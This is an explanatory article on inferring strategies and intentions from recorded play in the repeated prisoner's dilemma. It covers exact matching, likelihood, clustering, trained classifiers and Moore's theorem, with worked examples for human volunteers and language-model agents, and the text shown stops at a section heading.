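# Inferring intentions from behaviour: the limits of strategy classification for AI systems

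## What is a strategy, and how does it differ from an intention?

Strategy classification names the rule that best accounts for a player's recorded choices in a repeated game. Economists have used it on laboratory volunteers, and researchers now also use it on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which companies deploy as agents that negotiate and decide for users. In a typical study, two copies of a model play a simple game against each other for ten rounds. A classifier, a program that learns to sort records of play by type, then labels each copy's moves with a strategy such as Tit-for-Tat or Always Defect.

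Readers tend to take a strategy's name as more than a description of moves. Tit-for-Tat is a rule of reciprocity, so readers can easily conclude that a model playing it wants fairness or means to punish cheats. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) motivates its classifier by the need to capture "the underlying intentions that guide their decisions". This requires two inferences, one from moves to a rule and another from the rule to a goal or intention, and getting the first right does not guarantee getting the second right.

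### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The game in nearly all of this work is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each receives the reward, R. If both defect, each receives the punishment, P. When only one defects, the defector collects the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator is left with the sucker's payoff, S. Huynh and colleagues list the values T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, which give this table (the player's own payoff comes first):

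| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Player defects | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a single round, defection always gives a higher payoff: 10 instead of 6 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 0 against a defector. But two players who both defect get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by cooperating. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S (here 10 > 6 > 2 > 0) create the same dilemma. For repeated play, theorists add the condition 2R > T + S (here 12 > 10), because otherwise two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating steadily.

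Repetition matters because a move now can change what the partner does later. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w, so that a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Suppose also that the partner cooperates until the player first defects, then always defects. Steady cooperation earns 6/(1 − w) in expectation. Defecting from the start earns 10 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 10 + 2w/(1 − w). Cooperation does at least as well whenever w is 1/2 or more, so a player who cares only about its own points can have good reason to cooperate.

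Experiments on language models often announce the number of rounds. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), for example, announced ten. Players who know which round is last have no future cooperation to protect in it, and the standard argument for defection works backwards from there. The same study presented the payoffs as penalties to minimise, with T = 0, R = 2, P = 6 and S = 10. In the matrix the models saw, two players who both choose Option A get 6 each, two who both choose Option B get 2 each, and a lone A gets 0 while the lone B gets 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma whether the numbers are rewards or penalties, but B is the defecting choice if they are rewards and the cooperative one if they are penalties. (Huynh and colleagues describe this matrix by its reward ordering yet score A as defection, which fits only the penalty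 reading.) The Arabic and Chinese prompts present the numbers as penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward, so it is unclear which option a player following the instructions should treat as cooperation. Even calling a move "cooperate" assumes something about what the numbers are worth to the player.

### Moves, histories and strategies

A move is one choice in one round. A history is everything both players have done before the current round. A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, after every possible history, including histories that never occur.

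Under the last clause of that definition, a strategy contains much more than a record of play. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible histories before the tenth move alone. A complete strategy for a ten-round game needs 349,525 entries, one for each history possible before any of the ten moves, and a single game shows only ten of those entries.

The well-known strategies are far more compact. A memory-one rule depends only on what both players did in the previous round, so five entries describe it: the first move, and the move after each of R, S, T and P. There are 2⁵ = 32 deterministic memory-one rules. Four of them are standard in the field, and the first four strategy columns below show their moves, as tabulated in the 2026 study by Han and colleagues. The last column is Grim, which defects forever once the opponent has defected.

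| Situation | AllC (always cooperate) | AllD (always defect) | Tit-for-Tat | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Grim (if it never slips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | C | D | C | C | C |
| After R (both cooperated) | C | D | C | C | C |
| After S (player cooperated, partner defected) | C | D | D | D | D |
| After T (player defected, partner cooperated) | C | D | C | D | D |
| After P (both defected) | C | D | D | C | D |

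Tit-for-Tat copies the partner's last move. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift repeats its own last move after a good payoff (10 or 6) and switches after a bad one (2 or 0). The two rules choose different moves only after T, where the player defected and the partner cooperated, and P, where both defected. After T, a Tit-for-Tat player cooperates, while a Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player defects again.

Grim works as a memory-one rule only if its player never slips. In that case the player needs to know only the previous round's outcome, since R means the partner has never defected and T means retaliation is already under way. After a slip, the player has to remember further back. The table includes Grim because people seem to play something like it. *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a statistical clustering of human play in laboratory experiments, found five groups, which lie close to AllD, AllC,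 Tit-for-Tat, Grim and "suspicious" Tit-for-Tat (the version that opens with a defection). Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is not among them, but both language-model studies include it in their list of candidates and leave out Grim.

### One record, several explanations

Players do not always do what their rule prescribes. An execution error is a round in which a player departs from its own rule, and modellers usually assume that this happens with a fixed small probability. Han, Pereira and Santos, in *Corpus-based Intention Recognition in Cooperation Dilemmas* (2012), set it at 5% and give a short worked record of a Tit-for-Tat player:

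| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat player | C | C | D | D | D |
| Partner | C | D | D | C | D |

The partner cooperated in round 4, so Tit-for-Tat calls for cooperation in round 5. The player defects by mistake.

A Grim player in the same position would make exactly the same five moves, without any mistakes, even though its strategy is different. The partner defects in round 2, so the Grim player defects in every round from round 3 onwards.

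Two players can also follow the same strategy with different intentions. Suppose both follow Grim exactly. One wants as many points as possible and regards permanent retaliation as the best deterrent. The other does not care about points and wants anyone who defects to suffer for it. They would still make the same move after every history, including those that this game never reached.

There are three levels to distinguish: the moves, the strategy that produced them, and the goal or intention behind the strategy. A goal is the outcome an agent's choices aim at, and theorists often write it as a reward or utility function. An intention is an agent's commitment to bring something about for a reason, though philosophers disagree about what having one requires. A program hard-coded to play Grim might have no intention at all.

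The payoff table doesn't establish a model's goal, because the experimenters set the payoffs. Han and colleagues state in their 2026 study that standard theory predicts a model's play only if its choices respond to nothing but the stated penalties. Their prompt also contained a story about a criminal interrogation and a line such as "You are selfish", and either could affect the model's choices. Even players with the same goal may need different strategies, depending on how long they expect the game to last. Against a Grim partner, a player who wants only points should cooperate when w is above 1/2 and defect from the first round when it is below.

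### Where "behavioural intention" comes from

Some of the literature uses the word "intention" for the middle level. This usage goes back to work by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues on how cooperation evolves, though they first used the word differently. In 2011, *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, by Han, Pereira and Santos, presented a model in which reasons cause intentions and intentions cause actions, a scheme it traces to the philosopher Michael Bratman. The reason in the model was how far the co-player trusted its opponent. The intention was either cooperative or defecting, and the paper explained it as the general character of a player. An intention in this sense is coarser than a strategy, and a reason causes it.

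The 2012 paper removed the layer of reasons and added more intentions. In its model, "conceivable intentions are the strategies already known to the intention recognizer", and recognising an intention means finding which of AllC, AllD, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift makes the observed moves most probable.

This definition was sensible for Han and colleagues, who wanted an artificial player that could identify its co-player's rule and choose the most profitable reply. Their player defects against AllC and AllD, cooperates with Tit-for-Tat, and cooperates with Win-Stay-Lose-Shift only after R or P. The most profitable reply to Tit-for-Tat is the same whether the co-player follows it out of fairness, out of greed or because it was programmed to.

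Fujimoto and Kaneko (2018), in *Functional Dynamics by Intention Recognition in Iterated Games*, similarly define a player's intention as a function that takes the other player's action and returns the player's own. Alessandro Di Stefano, Han and others then used the phrase "behavioural intention" in the title of *Recognition of Behavioural Intention in Repeated Games using Machine Learning* (2023), where they treat the task as sorting noisy sequences of actions by strategy. Huynh and colleagues applied the phrase to language models, and the 2026 study explicitly defines it as a decision rule that maps the history of an interaction to the next action.

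Under this definition, a model's behavioural intention is the same as its strategy, so inferring it requires only the first inference, and the second, from strategy to intention, is no longer needed. This does no harm while everyone remembers the definition, but it is hard not to slip back into the ordinary meaning of "intention". Huynh and colleagues state early on that cooperative or free-riding behaviour in language models "does not reflect genuine intentions or internal goals", but they introduce the classifier as a way to get past what agents do to why they do it, and to interpret "the motivations behind agents' actions". A decision rule cannot show those motivations, as the two Grim players illustrate. The 2026 study, which shares many of the same authors, is more cautious. It reports which rule a record most resembles and states that this does not identify the rule a model is running,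 let alone a motive.

### Identifiable and observationally equivalent

In statistics and economics, two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they predict the same data under a given way of observing. A strategy or goal is identifiable when no rival hypothesis under consideration is observationally equivalent to it.

Whether two strategies can be told apart depends partly on how the players are observed. Against a partner who always cooperates, players using AllC, Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and Grim all cooperate in every round if nobody makes a mistake. Han and colleagues (2026) make this point about the first three strategies and add that no method can separate them on that evidence. More rounds of mutual cooperation would not help, but a single defection by the partner would distinguish AllC from the others, because an AllC player would still cooperate in the next round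 and the others would defect.

Whether a record of play identifies a strategy also depends on which candidates are considered. If AllC and AllD are the only candidates, ten rounds of mutual cooperation identify AllC. If Tit-for-Tat is also a candidate, the same record no longer identifies AllC, because Tit-for-Tat would have produced the same moves.

Two strategies can be hard to tell apart from a short record without being observationally equivalent. An observer could distinguish Tit-for-Tat from Grim by watching longer play against a varied partner, and the five-round record above already favours Grim. With a 5% error rate, Grim makes the record 19 times as probable as Tit-for-Tat does, because Tit-for-Tat needs one slip to explain it and Grim needs none. Han, Pereira and Santos nevertheless wrote the record for a Tit-for-Tat player, and their recogniser could not have returned Grim because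 it was not on their list. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift was on the list, and it also fits the record with one slip, in round 4 instead of round 5.

Goals can be equivalent in the same sense. The Grim player who wants points and the Grim player who wants defectors to suffer make the same move after every history, so an observer who knew all 349,525 entries of their shared strategy still could not tell them apart by watching this game.

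## How are strategies inferred from a record of moves?

Researchers infer strategies from recorded moves in five main ways. Exact matching, likelihood estimation and trained classifiers compare the record with a list of candidate strategies. The other two methods, conditional cooperation rates and clustering, don't require a list. They describe how a player behaved, and the researcher then decides whether to name that pattern as a strategy.

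The table below shows a made-up record of ten rounds. Under the moves, it lists what each of the five strategies introduced earlier prescribes in each round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | |
| Player | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | D | C | |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | 9 |
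| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | C | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | D | D | 7 |
| Grim | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | 7 |
| AllC | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | 6 |
| AllD | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | 4 |

### Exact matching

Exact matching starts with a record of moves and a list of deterministic rules. For each round, the observer works out which move each rule prescribes and eliminates any rule whose move differs from the player's. The remaining rules form the consistent set, which may contain one rule, several or none.

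The observer has to apply each rule to the history that actually occurred. For instance, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift prescribes defection in round 5, but the player cooperated, and so did the opponent. For round 6, the observer therefore applies the rule to mutual cooperation, and it prescribes cooperation. If the player had followed the rule and defected in round 5, it would have prescribed defection again in round 6.

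In the example, the player's opening move rules out AllD, and the defection in round 4 rules out AllC. The return to cooperation in round 5 rules out Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and Grim. In round 8, the player responds to mutual defection, the last of the four outcomes to come up, and Tit-for-Tat is then the only one of the 32 deterministic memory-one rules that still fits. The player defects in round 9 although the partner has just cooperated, so none of the 32 rules fits the whole record.

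Exact matching assumes that players never slip and never change their rule. A player who slips in 5% of rounds gets through ten rounds without a slip about 60% of the time, but through a hundred rounds only 0.6% of the time. On long records, exact matching would therefore reject nearly every player's true rule.

Researchers can relax the requirement of a perfect fit. In *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006) studied trust games, in which one player decides whether to hand money to another, who may return some of it. They looked for a small set of strategies that accounts for many players' records at once, weighing the better fit from each added strategy against a penalty for adding it.

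### Likelihood

A likelihood calculation allows for slips directly. Suppose that a player follows its rule with probability β in every round and otherwise makes the opposite move. If the rule matches m of the n moves, then the probability of the player's moves, given the partner's, is

β^m × (1 − β)^(n − m)

The formula assumes that slips are independent of each other and equally likely in every round, so it makes no difference which rounds the mismatches fall in. β should be above 1/2, since otherwise the player would break the rule at least as often as follow it.

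With β = 0.95, the five candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Matches | Probability of the record | How many times better Tit-for-Tat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 9 | 0.032 | – |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 7 | 0.000087 | 361 |
| Grim | 7 | 0.000087 | 361 |
| AllC | 6 | 0.0000046 | 6,859 |
| AllD | 4 | 0.000000013 | 2,476,099 |

Each additional match multiplies the probability by β/(1 − β), which is 19 here. An observer who considered all five strategies equally likely beforehand would now give Tit-for-Tat a probability of 99.4%.

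These ratios depend heavily on the error rate. With β = 0.8, each extra match multiplies a rule's likelihood by only 4, and Tit-for-Tat's lead over Win-Stay-Lose-Shift shrinks from 361 to 16. An observer who doesn't know β can estimate it from the data. For a single player and a single rule, the value that makes the record most probable is m/n, which is 0.9 for Tit-for-Tat here.

Likelihood works very well when the true rule is on the list and the record is long. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to simulated games of rock-paper-scissors lasting 100 to 1,000 rounds and identified the players' strategies correctly in every case.

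### From one player to a population

Experimental economists usually want to know how common each strategy is among their volunteers, and they have a separate record of each person's moves. Their standard tool is strategy frequency estimation, which James Bland's *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation* traces to Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) and Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012).

The method assumes that each player uses one strategy from the list throughout, but that the observer doesn't know which. Let φₛ be the share of the population that uses strategy s. Let nᵢ be the number of moves player i made, and mᵢₛ the number of those that match strategy s. The probability of player i's record is then an average over the candidates, weighted by their shares. Taking logarithms and adding up over players gives the log-likelihood:

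log L = Σᵢ log [ Σₛ φₛ × β^(mᵢₛ) × (1 − β)^(nᵢ − mᵢₛ) ]

A computer searches for the population shares and the value of β that make this as large as possible. To label an individual, the researcher multiplies each strategy's estimated share by the probability the strategy gives to that person's record, then divides each product by the sum of the products for all the candidate strategies. Common strategies therefore start with an advantage in every individual case.

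Bland re-estimated the shares from Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, using a Bayesian version of the method. The volunteers played under six treatments, which differed in the payoff for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) and in the probability of another round (1/2 or 3/4). The six candidate strategies were the five in the table above and a rule that answers a defection with two rounds of punishment. In the treatment least favourable to cooperation, the estimates were 83% AllD and 9% Tit-for-Tat. In the most favourable one, AllD fell to 2% and Tit-for-Tat rose to 46%, while the two-round punishment rule had 21% and Grim had 15%.

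Estimates for individual strategies can be imprecise. The 46% estimate for Tit-for-Tat has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and the 15% estimate for Grim has a standard deviation of 10. Bland's prior also pulls every share towards one sixth, so a strategy that nobody used would still have an estimated share of about 2%. Giving each participant a separate error rate barely changed the results.

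Such estimates are hard to check because the true strategies are normally unknown. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, got around this by having volunteers state their strategies. Most chose AllD, Tit-for-Tat or Grim. The economists then tried to recover these choices from the round-by-round moves alone, and found that statistical methods could do so fairly well, though only under certain conditions. This is much better evidence than a good fit to the moves, because it compares the inferred strategies with the strategies the volunteers stated.

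The researcher still chooses the list of candidate strategies. Dvorak's *stratEst* presents a software package for estimating strategy frequencies, in which users write their own candidates, simulate data from them and compare models with different lists.

### Cooperation after each outcome

An observer can also skip the candidates and ask how often the player cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. This takes nothing more than counting. The result is an estimated memory-one rule with probabilities in place of fixed moves. In the ten-round record, the player opened with cooperation and then behaved as follows:

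| Previous round | Times it came up | Times the player then cooperated | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (both cooperated) | 3 | 3 | 100% | 29–100% |
| S (only the player cooperated) | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0–84% |
| T (only the partner cooperated) | 3 | 2 | 67% | 9–99% |
| P (both defected) | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0–98% |

The estimates resemble Tit-for-Tat, which would give 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%. But with only nine transitions, the intervals, calculated by the standard exact method for proportions, are wide, and the record is compatible with many combinations of the four probabilities. The likelihood calculation gave a far more decisive answer from the same moves because it considered only five rules, while this method considers every combination.

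Four separate rates are still much more informative than one overall cooperation rate. The player cooperated in six of ten rounds, but someone who ignored the partner and cooperated at random 60% of the time might do the same. Wang and colleagues make the same point about rock-paper-scissors, where two players can choose each move equally often even though one picks moves at random and the other reacts to what just happened.

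The method assumes that only the previous round matters and that the player's tendencies stay constant. If a player looks further back, the estimates can make a fixed rule look random. The 67% after T could mean that the player forgives at random about two times in three, or that something earlier in the game determined each move.

### Clustering and hidden Markov models

Pooling many players makes estimates of cooperation rates more precise, but the pooled rates may not describe any individual player. Suppose half of a population always cooperates and the other half always defects. Only cooperators ever receive the sucker's payoff (S), and only defectors ever receive the temptation payoff (T), so the pooled cooperation rate would be 100% after S and 0% after T. Players would appear to be responding to the previous round, although all of them ignore it.

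Pooled data from people show some of this pattern. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, had 188 volunteers in Brussels play 100 rounds without telling them when the game would end. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 4 and the partner nothing. In one treatment 92 people kept the same partner throughout, and in the other 96 people met a new partner every round. Their counts give these rates of cooperation:

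| Previous round | Same partner | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| R (both cooperated) | 95% | 80% |
| S (only the player cooperated) | 57% | 59% |
| T (only the partner cooperated) | 33% | 15% |
| P (both defected) | 10% | 13% |

(The paper prints 77% for the top left figure, but its counts give 95%, or 3,910 cooperative moves out of 4,122.) Tit-for-Tat players would cooperate after T and defect after S. The pooled volunteers tended to do the opposite, possibly because people tend to repeat their last move, because some people are more cooperative than others, or both.

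Montero-Porras and colleagues used k-means clustering to separate different kinds of player. This algorithm describes each player by a few numbers and places a chosen number of centres among the players. It then assigns each player to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers chose the number of groups by finding the elbow, the point beyond which extra groups hardly improved the fit. In *Which Strategies Do People Use in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma?*, Tubul applied the same two methods to a large existing set of laboratory data.

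The Brussels analysis clustered people in two steps. It first grouped them by how often they experienced each of the four outcomes, because the same move can mean different things in different circumstances. For example, a defection may exploit a cooperative partner or respond to a hostile one. Within each group, it then clustered people by how often they cooperated after each outcome. The first step produced three groups in each treatment. The second divided these into eight subgroups for fixed partners and eleven for changing partners.

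The researchers then fitted a hidden Markov model to each subgroup. In such a model, a player passes through a few unobserved states, each with a fixed probability for every possible observation. There were eight possible observations, such as "cooperated after mutual defection". Players could move through the states only in a fixed order and could not return to an earlier one, so the model could represent somebody who experiments at first and then settles down. The researchers tried up to four states, but one was enough for most subgroups.

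With fixed partners, 30 people experienced mostly mutual cooperation, 30 mostly mutual defection, and 32 a mixture. One of the two cooperative subgroups began much like Tit-for-Tat, answering defection with defection and returning to cooperation when the partner did. The other was more forgiving and sometimes tried cooperation after mutual defection, a pattern the researchers compare to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. After about 25 rounds, both subgroups had settled into steady cooperation. No single strategy name would describe a separate pair of players, who experimented for 25 rounds, defected against each other for the next 50, and cooperated for the last 25.

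Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that experiments shorter than 25 rounds mostly capture people learning the game. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge this concern about their ten-round games between language models, though a language model might not take the same number of rounds to learn as a person.

Clustering can find behaviour that no theorist has named, but the groups are less distinct than their labels suggest. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured the separation between groups with a score that is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 at best. Their subgroups scored between 0.30 and 0.69. Both partners' choices also determine the outcomes, so grouping people by outcomes partly groups them by the pair they were in rather than by the rule each person followed. The hidden Markov models have a related limitation, because their probabilities reflect how often a situation arose as well as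 what the player did in it. Once a pair has settled into cooperation, "cooperated after mutual cooperation" takes up nearly all the probability, whatever rule brought the pair there.

### Classifiers trained on simulated players

A supervised classifier learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Nobody knows the true strategy behind a person's or a language model's moves, so researchers write programs that follow known strategies and train the classifier on the games those programs play. Di Stefano and colleagues did this with several standard machine-learning methods in *Recognition of Behavioural Intention in Repeated Games using Machine Learning* (2023). They varied the amount of noise and the number of strategies in the simulated data, and report that the methods recognised the strategies with high accuracy.

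The 2012 recogniser by Han, Pereira and Santos is an early example of the design. It has four steps:

1. Encode each round as the previous outcome followed by the player's current move, with E for "empty" in the first round. The ten-round record above becomes EC, RC, RC, SD, TC, RC, SD, PD, TD, TC.
2. Simulate AllC, AllD, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players against every possible sequence of partner moves for games of five to ten rounds, 20 times each. That makes 40,320 training games per strategy.
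3. Add execution errors to these games at the 5% rate mentioned earlier.
4. Count how often each code appears in each strategy's games. For a new record, multiply the frequencies of its codes and return the strategy with the highest product.

Han, Pereira and Santos tested the recogniser on new games in which the partner moved at random. It labelled 82% of the games correctly. 99.9% of its AllD labels were correct, but only 58% of its Win-Stay-Lose-Shift labels were.

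Later classifiers replace the counting in the fourth step with a more flexible model. Huynh and colleagues compared several types, including a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence in order and carries information forward. The LSTM did best on simulated games with 5% errors, at about 94% accuracy.

Test accuracy measures how often the classifier recovers the rule that generated a simulated game, when that rule is on the list and the errors and partners resemble those in training. It doesn't measure how often the classifier labels a person or a language model correctly. The test also contains no unlisted strategies, so it can't show how the classifier handles them.

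The choice of simulated partner can also affect which strategy is inferred. In an example from Han, Pereira and Santos, a Tit-for-Tat player opens with two cooperative moves against a cooperating partner. After the first move, AllC, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift are tied, and the recogniser returns Tit-for-Tat because its designers gave that strategy priority in a tie. After the second move, the likelihood formula would still leave the three tied, but the recogniser switches to AllC because cooperation after mutual cooperation came up more often in AllC's training games. How often it came up depended on the partners in those games.

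A trained classifier may not be needed for this task. If the listed strategies are equally common and players make mistakes at a known, constant rate, no neural network can be more accurate on average than choosing the strategy that makes the recorded moves most likely. Trained classifiers are more useful when nobody can write down the strategies' rules, but simulating the training games already requires those rules.

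### Strategies that nobody listed

Exact matching, likelihood comparisons and trained classifiers can only return strategies that someone put on the list of candidates. If none of them fits, exact matching returns an empty set. Likelihood comparisons and classifiers normally return a resemblance label, which is the name of the candidate nearest to the record, whether or not it fits.

The ten-round record shows how much omitting a candidate strategy can change the result. A sterner version of Tit-for-Tat defects whenever the partner has just defected, and defects for one extra round after the partner defects twice in a row. The partner defected in rounds 6 and 7, so this rule defects in rounds 7, 8 and 9 and cooperates again in round 10. It matches all ten moves. If an observer adds it to the other five candidates and again considers all of them equally likely beforehand, the probability of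 Tit-for-Tat drops from 99.4% to 5%, and the sterner rule gets nearly all the rest. An observer might reasonably give such an unusual rule a lower starting probability, but can only do so after thinking of it.

A person can also get a confident label when none of the candidate strategies describes them. One participant whose match counts Bland prints made 25 moves in the treatment least favourable to cooperation. Of these, 13 match AllD, 12 match AllC, 11 match Tit-for-Tat and 11 match Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, while the other two candidates match fewer. Choosing moves by coin toss would match any of these rules about as often. Yet with Bland's estimates for that treatment, the formula for labelling individuals gives AllD a probability of 99.8%, because AllD is common in that population and has one more match than the next-best candidate.

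Checking how many of the player's moves match the winning strategy would catch this case. Bland's estimated error rate for the treatment is 6%, so a real AllD player should match AllD on 23 or 24 moves out of 25, not 13. Researchers can therefore report how well the winning strategy fits the moves, as well as how much better it fits than the others. A classifier's confidence scores don't show how well a strategy fits the moves if they are probabilities that must add up to 1 across the listed strategies. A score of 0.9 for one strategy then means that the others look much less likely.

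Researchers can also search a much larger space of rules. *The Ghost in the Machine* (Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller, 2004) represents strategies as finite-state machines. Each machine has a few internal states, a probability of each action in each state, and fixed rules for moving between states. Grim, for example, needs two states, one for cooperating and one for retaliating. The paper's procedure estimates from the data how many different machines a population uses, how many states each has and how the states connect. Such a search could find the sterner Tit-for-Tat without anyone having named it, but ten rounds would provide little evidence for that machine over the many others that also match all ten moves.

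## Which strategies produce the same moves?

Many strategies may match every move in the same record. If both players cooperate in all ten rounds, for instance, AllC, Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and Grim each match all ten of the player's moves. The likelihood formula then gives the record a probability of β¹⁰ under each strategy, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1 for any β.

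An observer who gave each of the four strategies a probability of 25% before the game should therefore still give each 25% afterwards. Each further round of mutual cooperation would multiply all four likelihoods by β and leave their ratios at 1.

Eight of the 32 deterministic memory-one rules fit this record. The game shows the player's opening move and its response to mutual cooperation (R), but not the rule's other three entries. Each of those could be C or D, which leaves 2³ = 8 rules. Ten rounds of mutual defection also leave eight, including AllD and Suspicious Tit-for-Tat.

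In general, if the player has responded to k of the four possible outcomes, and at least one memory-one rule fits, then exactly 2^(4 − k) of them fit. The variety of outcomes therefore matters more than the length of the game. Five rounds can be enough:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | D | D | C | C |
| Player | C | C | D | D | C |

Here the player responds to all four outcomes: R in round 2, S in round 3, P in round 4 and T in round 5. Tit-for-Tat is therefore the only one of the 32 rules that fits. A thousand rounds of mutual cooperation would still leave eight rules that fit.

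### Counting the strategies that fit

Most strategies are not memory-one rules. To count them all, suppose first that the player never slips. It can then work out its own past moves from its rule and the partner's moves, so a deterministic strategy needs only one entry for each possible sequence of partner moves. There is one such sequence before round 1 (the empty one), two before round 2, four before round 3, and so on up to 512 before round 10, for a total of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 entries. The 349,525 entries mentioned earlier also cover histories that the player could reach only by slipping.

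A two-round game is small enough to check by hand. A strategy specifies the opening move, the move after the partner cooperates and the move after the partner defects, so there are eight strategies. Suppose both players cooperate in round 1 and the player being classified cooperates again in round 2. Two strategies fit, because that player might have either cooperated or defected if the partner had defected. The one that would have cooperated is AllC. The other is Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift alike, since those three rules can't differ before round 3 unless the player makes a move by mistake.

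The same reasoning works for longer games. A game of n rounds shows n entries out of 2ⁿ − 1, and the others could be anything:

| Rounds | Entries in a strategy | Possible strategies | Strategies that fit any one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 | 67,108,864 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2¹⁰²³ | 2¹⁰¹³ |

Each observed move eliminates half of the remaining strategies, so ten moves leave one in every 1,024. But that is still 2¹⁰¹³ strategies, a 305-digit number. Every ten-round record leaves this same number, no matter how varied the play is.

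For any history that the game didn't reach, exactly half of these strategies cooperate and half defect. If an observer considers all strategies equally likely at the start, they can predict the player's moves against a new partner no better than chance once that partner moves differently from the old one. Seeing the whole strategy would take 512 games, one for each possible sequence of the partner's first nine moves.

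### Limiting the player's memory

Nobody considers all strategies equally likely, and the usual way to reduce the number of candidates is to limit how much of the history a strategy can use. The next table shows the effect of this limit for two records: the ten rounds of mutual cooperation, and the mixed ten-round record from the previous section, which Tit-for-Tat matched in nine rounds.

| What the rule can depend on | Possible rules | Fit mutual cooperation | Fit the mixed record |
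|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's last move | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Both players' moves in the last round | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Both players' moves in the last two rounds | 2,097,152 | 262,144 | 4,096 |
| All the partner's earlier moves | 2¹⁰²³ | 2¹⁰¹³ | 2¹⁰¹³ |

An observer who considers only rules with a memory of one round must explain the mixed record as Tit-for-Tat with one slip, or as some other rule with more slips. Among rules with a memory of two rounds, 4,096 explain the record without any slips. The ten moves alone can't show which description is right.

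A record can show that a memory limit is too strict for a player who never slips, as the mixed record does for a limit of one round, but it can't confirm that a limit is correct. Any rule with a short memory is also a rule with a longer memory that ignores the extra information, and many other long-memory rules will fit the same record. The limit is therefore an assumption. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (Nay and Gilligan, 2015) estimates strategies as finite-state machines and treats the number of states as a setting to adjust for the best predictions.

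People forget, which gives some reason to expect short memories in laboratory volunteers. There is less reason to expect them in language models. In the ten-round games that Han and colleagues ran in 2026, the prompt contained the running history of moves and penalties, so a model choosing its tenth move could see all nine earlier rounds. It might still have used only the last one, but the design didn't require that.

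### Moore's theorem

In 1956 Edward F. Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about an unknown finite-state machine by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. In a repeated game, the inputs are the partner's moves and the outputs are the player's. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would have produced the same outputs, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

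The second condition makes the theorem interesting because it requires Moore's rival machine to play a different strategy. Without it, the rival could be a machine with different wiring that behaves identically in all circumstances. Such a machine is trivial to find, and in a game it would play the same strategy as the original.

Such a rival is easy to construct. Suppose an observer watches an AllC player for ten rounds. A machine with eleven states could make the same ten moves, whatever its partner did, by cooperating in its first ten states, moving to the next state each round, and then defecting forever in the eleventh. An eleventh round would distinguish it from AllC, but a twelve-state machine built the same way would still match AllC in that round.

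In *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, a paper mainly about quantum physics, Fields (2012) points out that observation can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Scientists can still propose a small machine as a hypothesis and test it, but they can't conclude from the tests that the hypothesis is complete.

If the number of states has a known limit, an observer can identify a strategy from a finite number of moves. Two states are enough for Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. If two machines with at most two states each play different strategies, some sequence of partner moves will make them choose different moves within three rounds. This is because they have at most four states between them, which allows only three separations, and each round must separate some states that had behaved alike until then, or no later round will.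 An observer could therefore learn a two-state player's complete strategy from four three-round games, one for each possible pair of partner moves in the first two rounds, as long as the player starts each game in the same state and never makes a mistake.

If two different strategies can each be run by a machine with at most n states, some sequence of partner moves will make them play differently within 2n − 1 rounds. With ten states, that means games of 19 rounds, and an observer would need 2¹⁸ = 262,144 games to cover every sequence of partner moves. The observer also has to learn the limit on states from something other than the record of moves, such as the player's source code. A language model running on a real computer has finitely many states, but it can distinguish so many histories in its prompt that the limit is far too high to be useful.

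### Predicting play without learning the strategy

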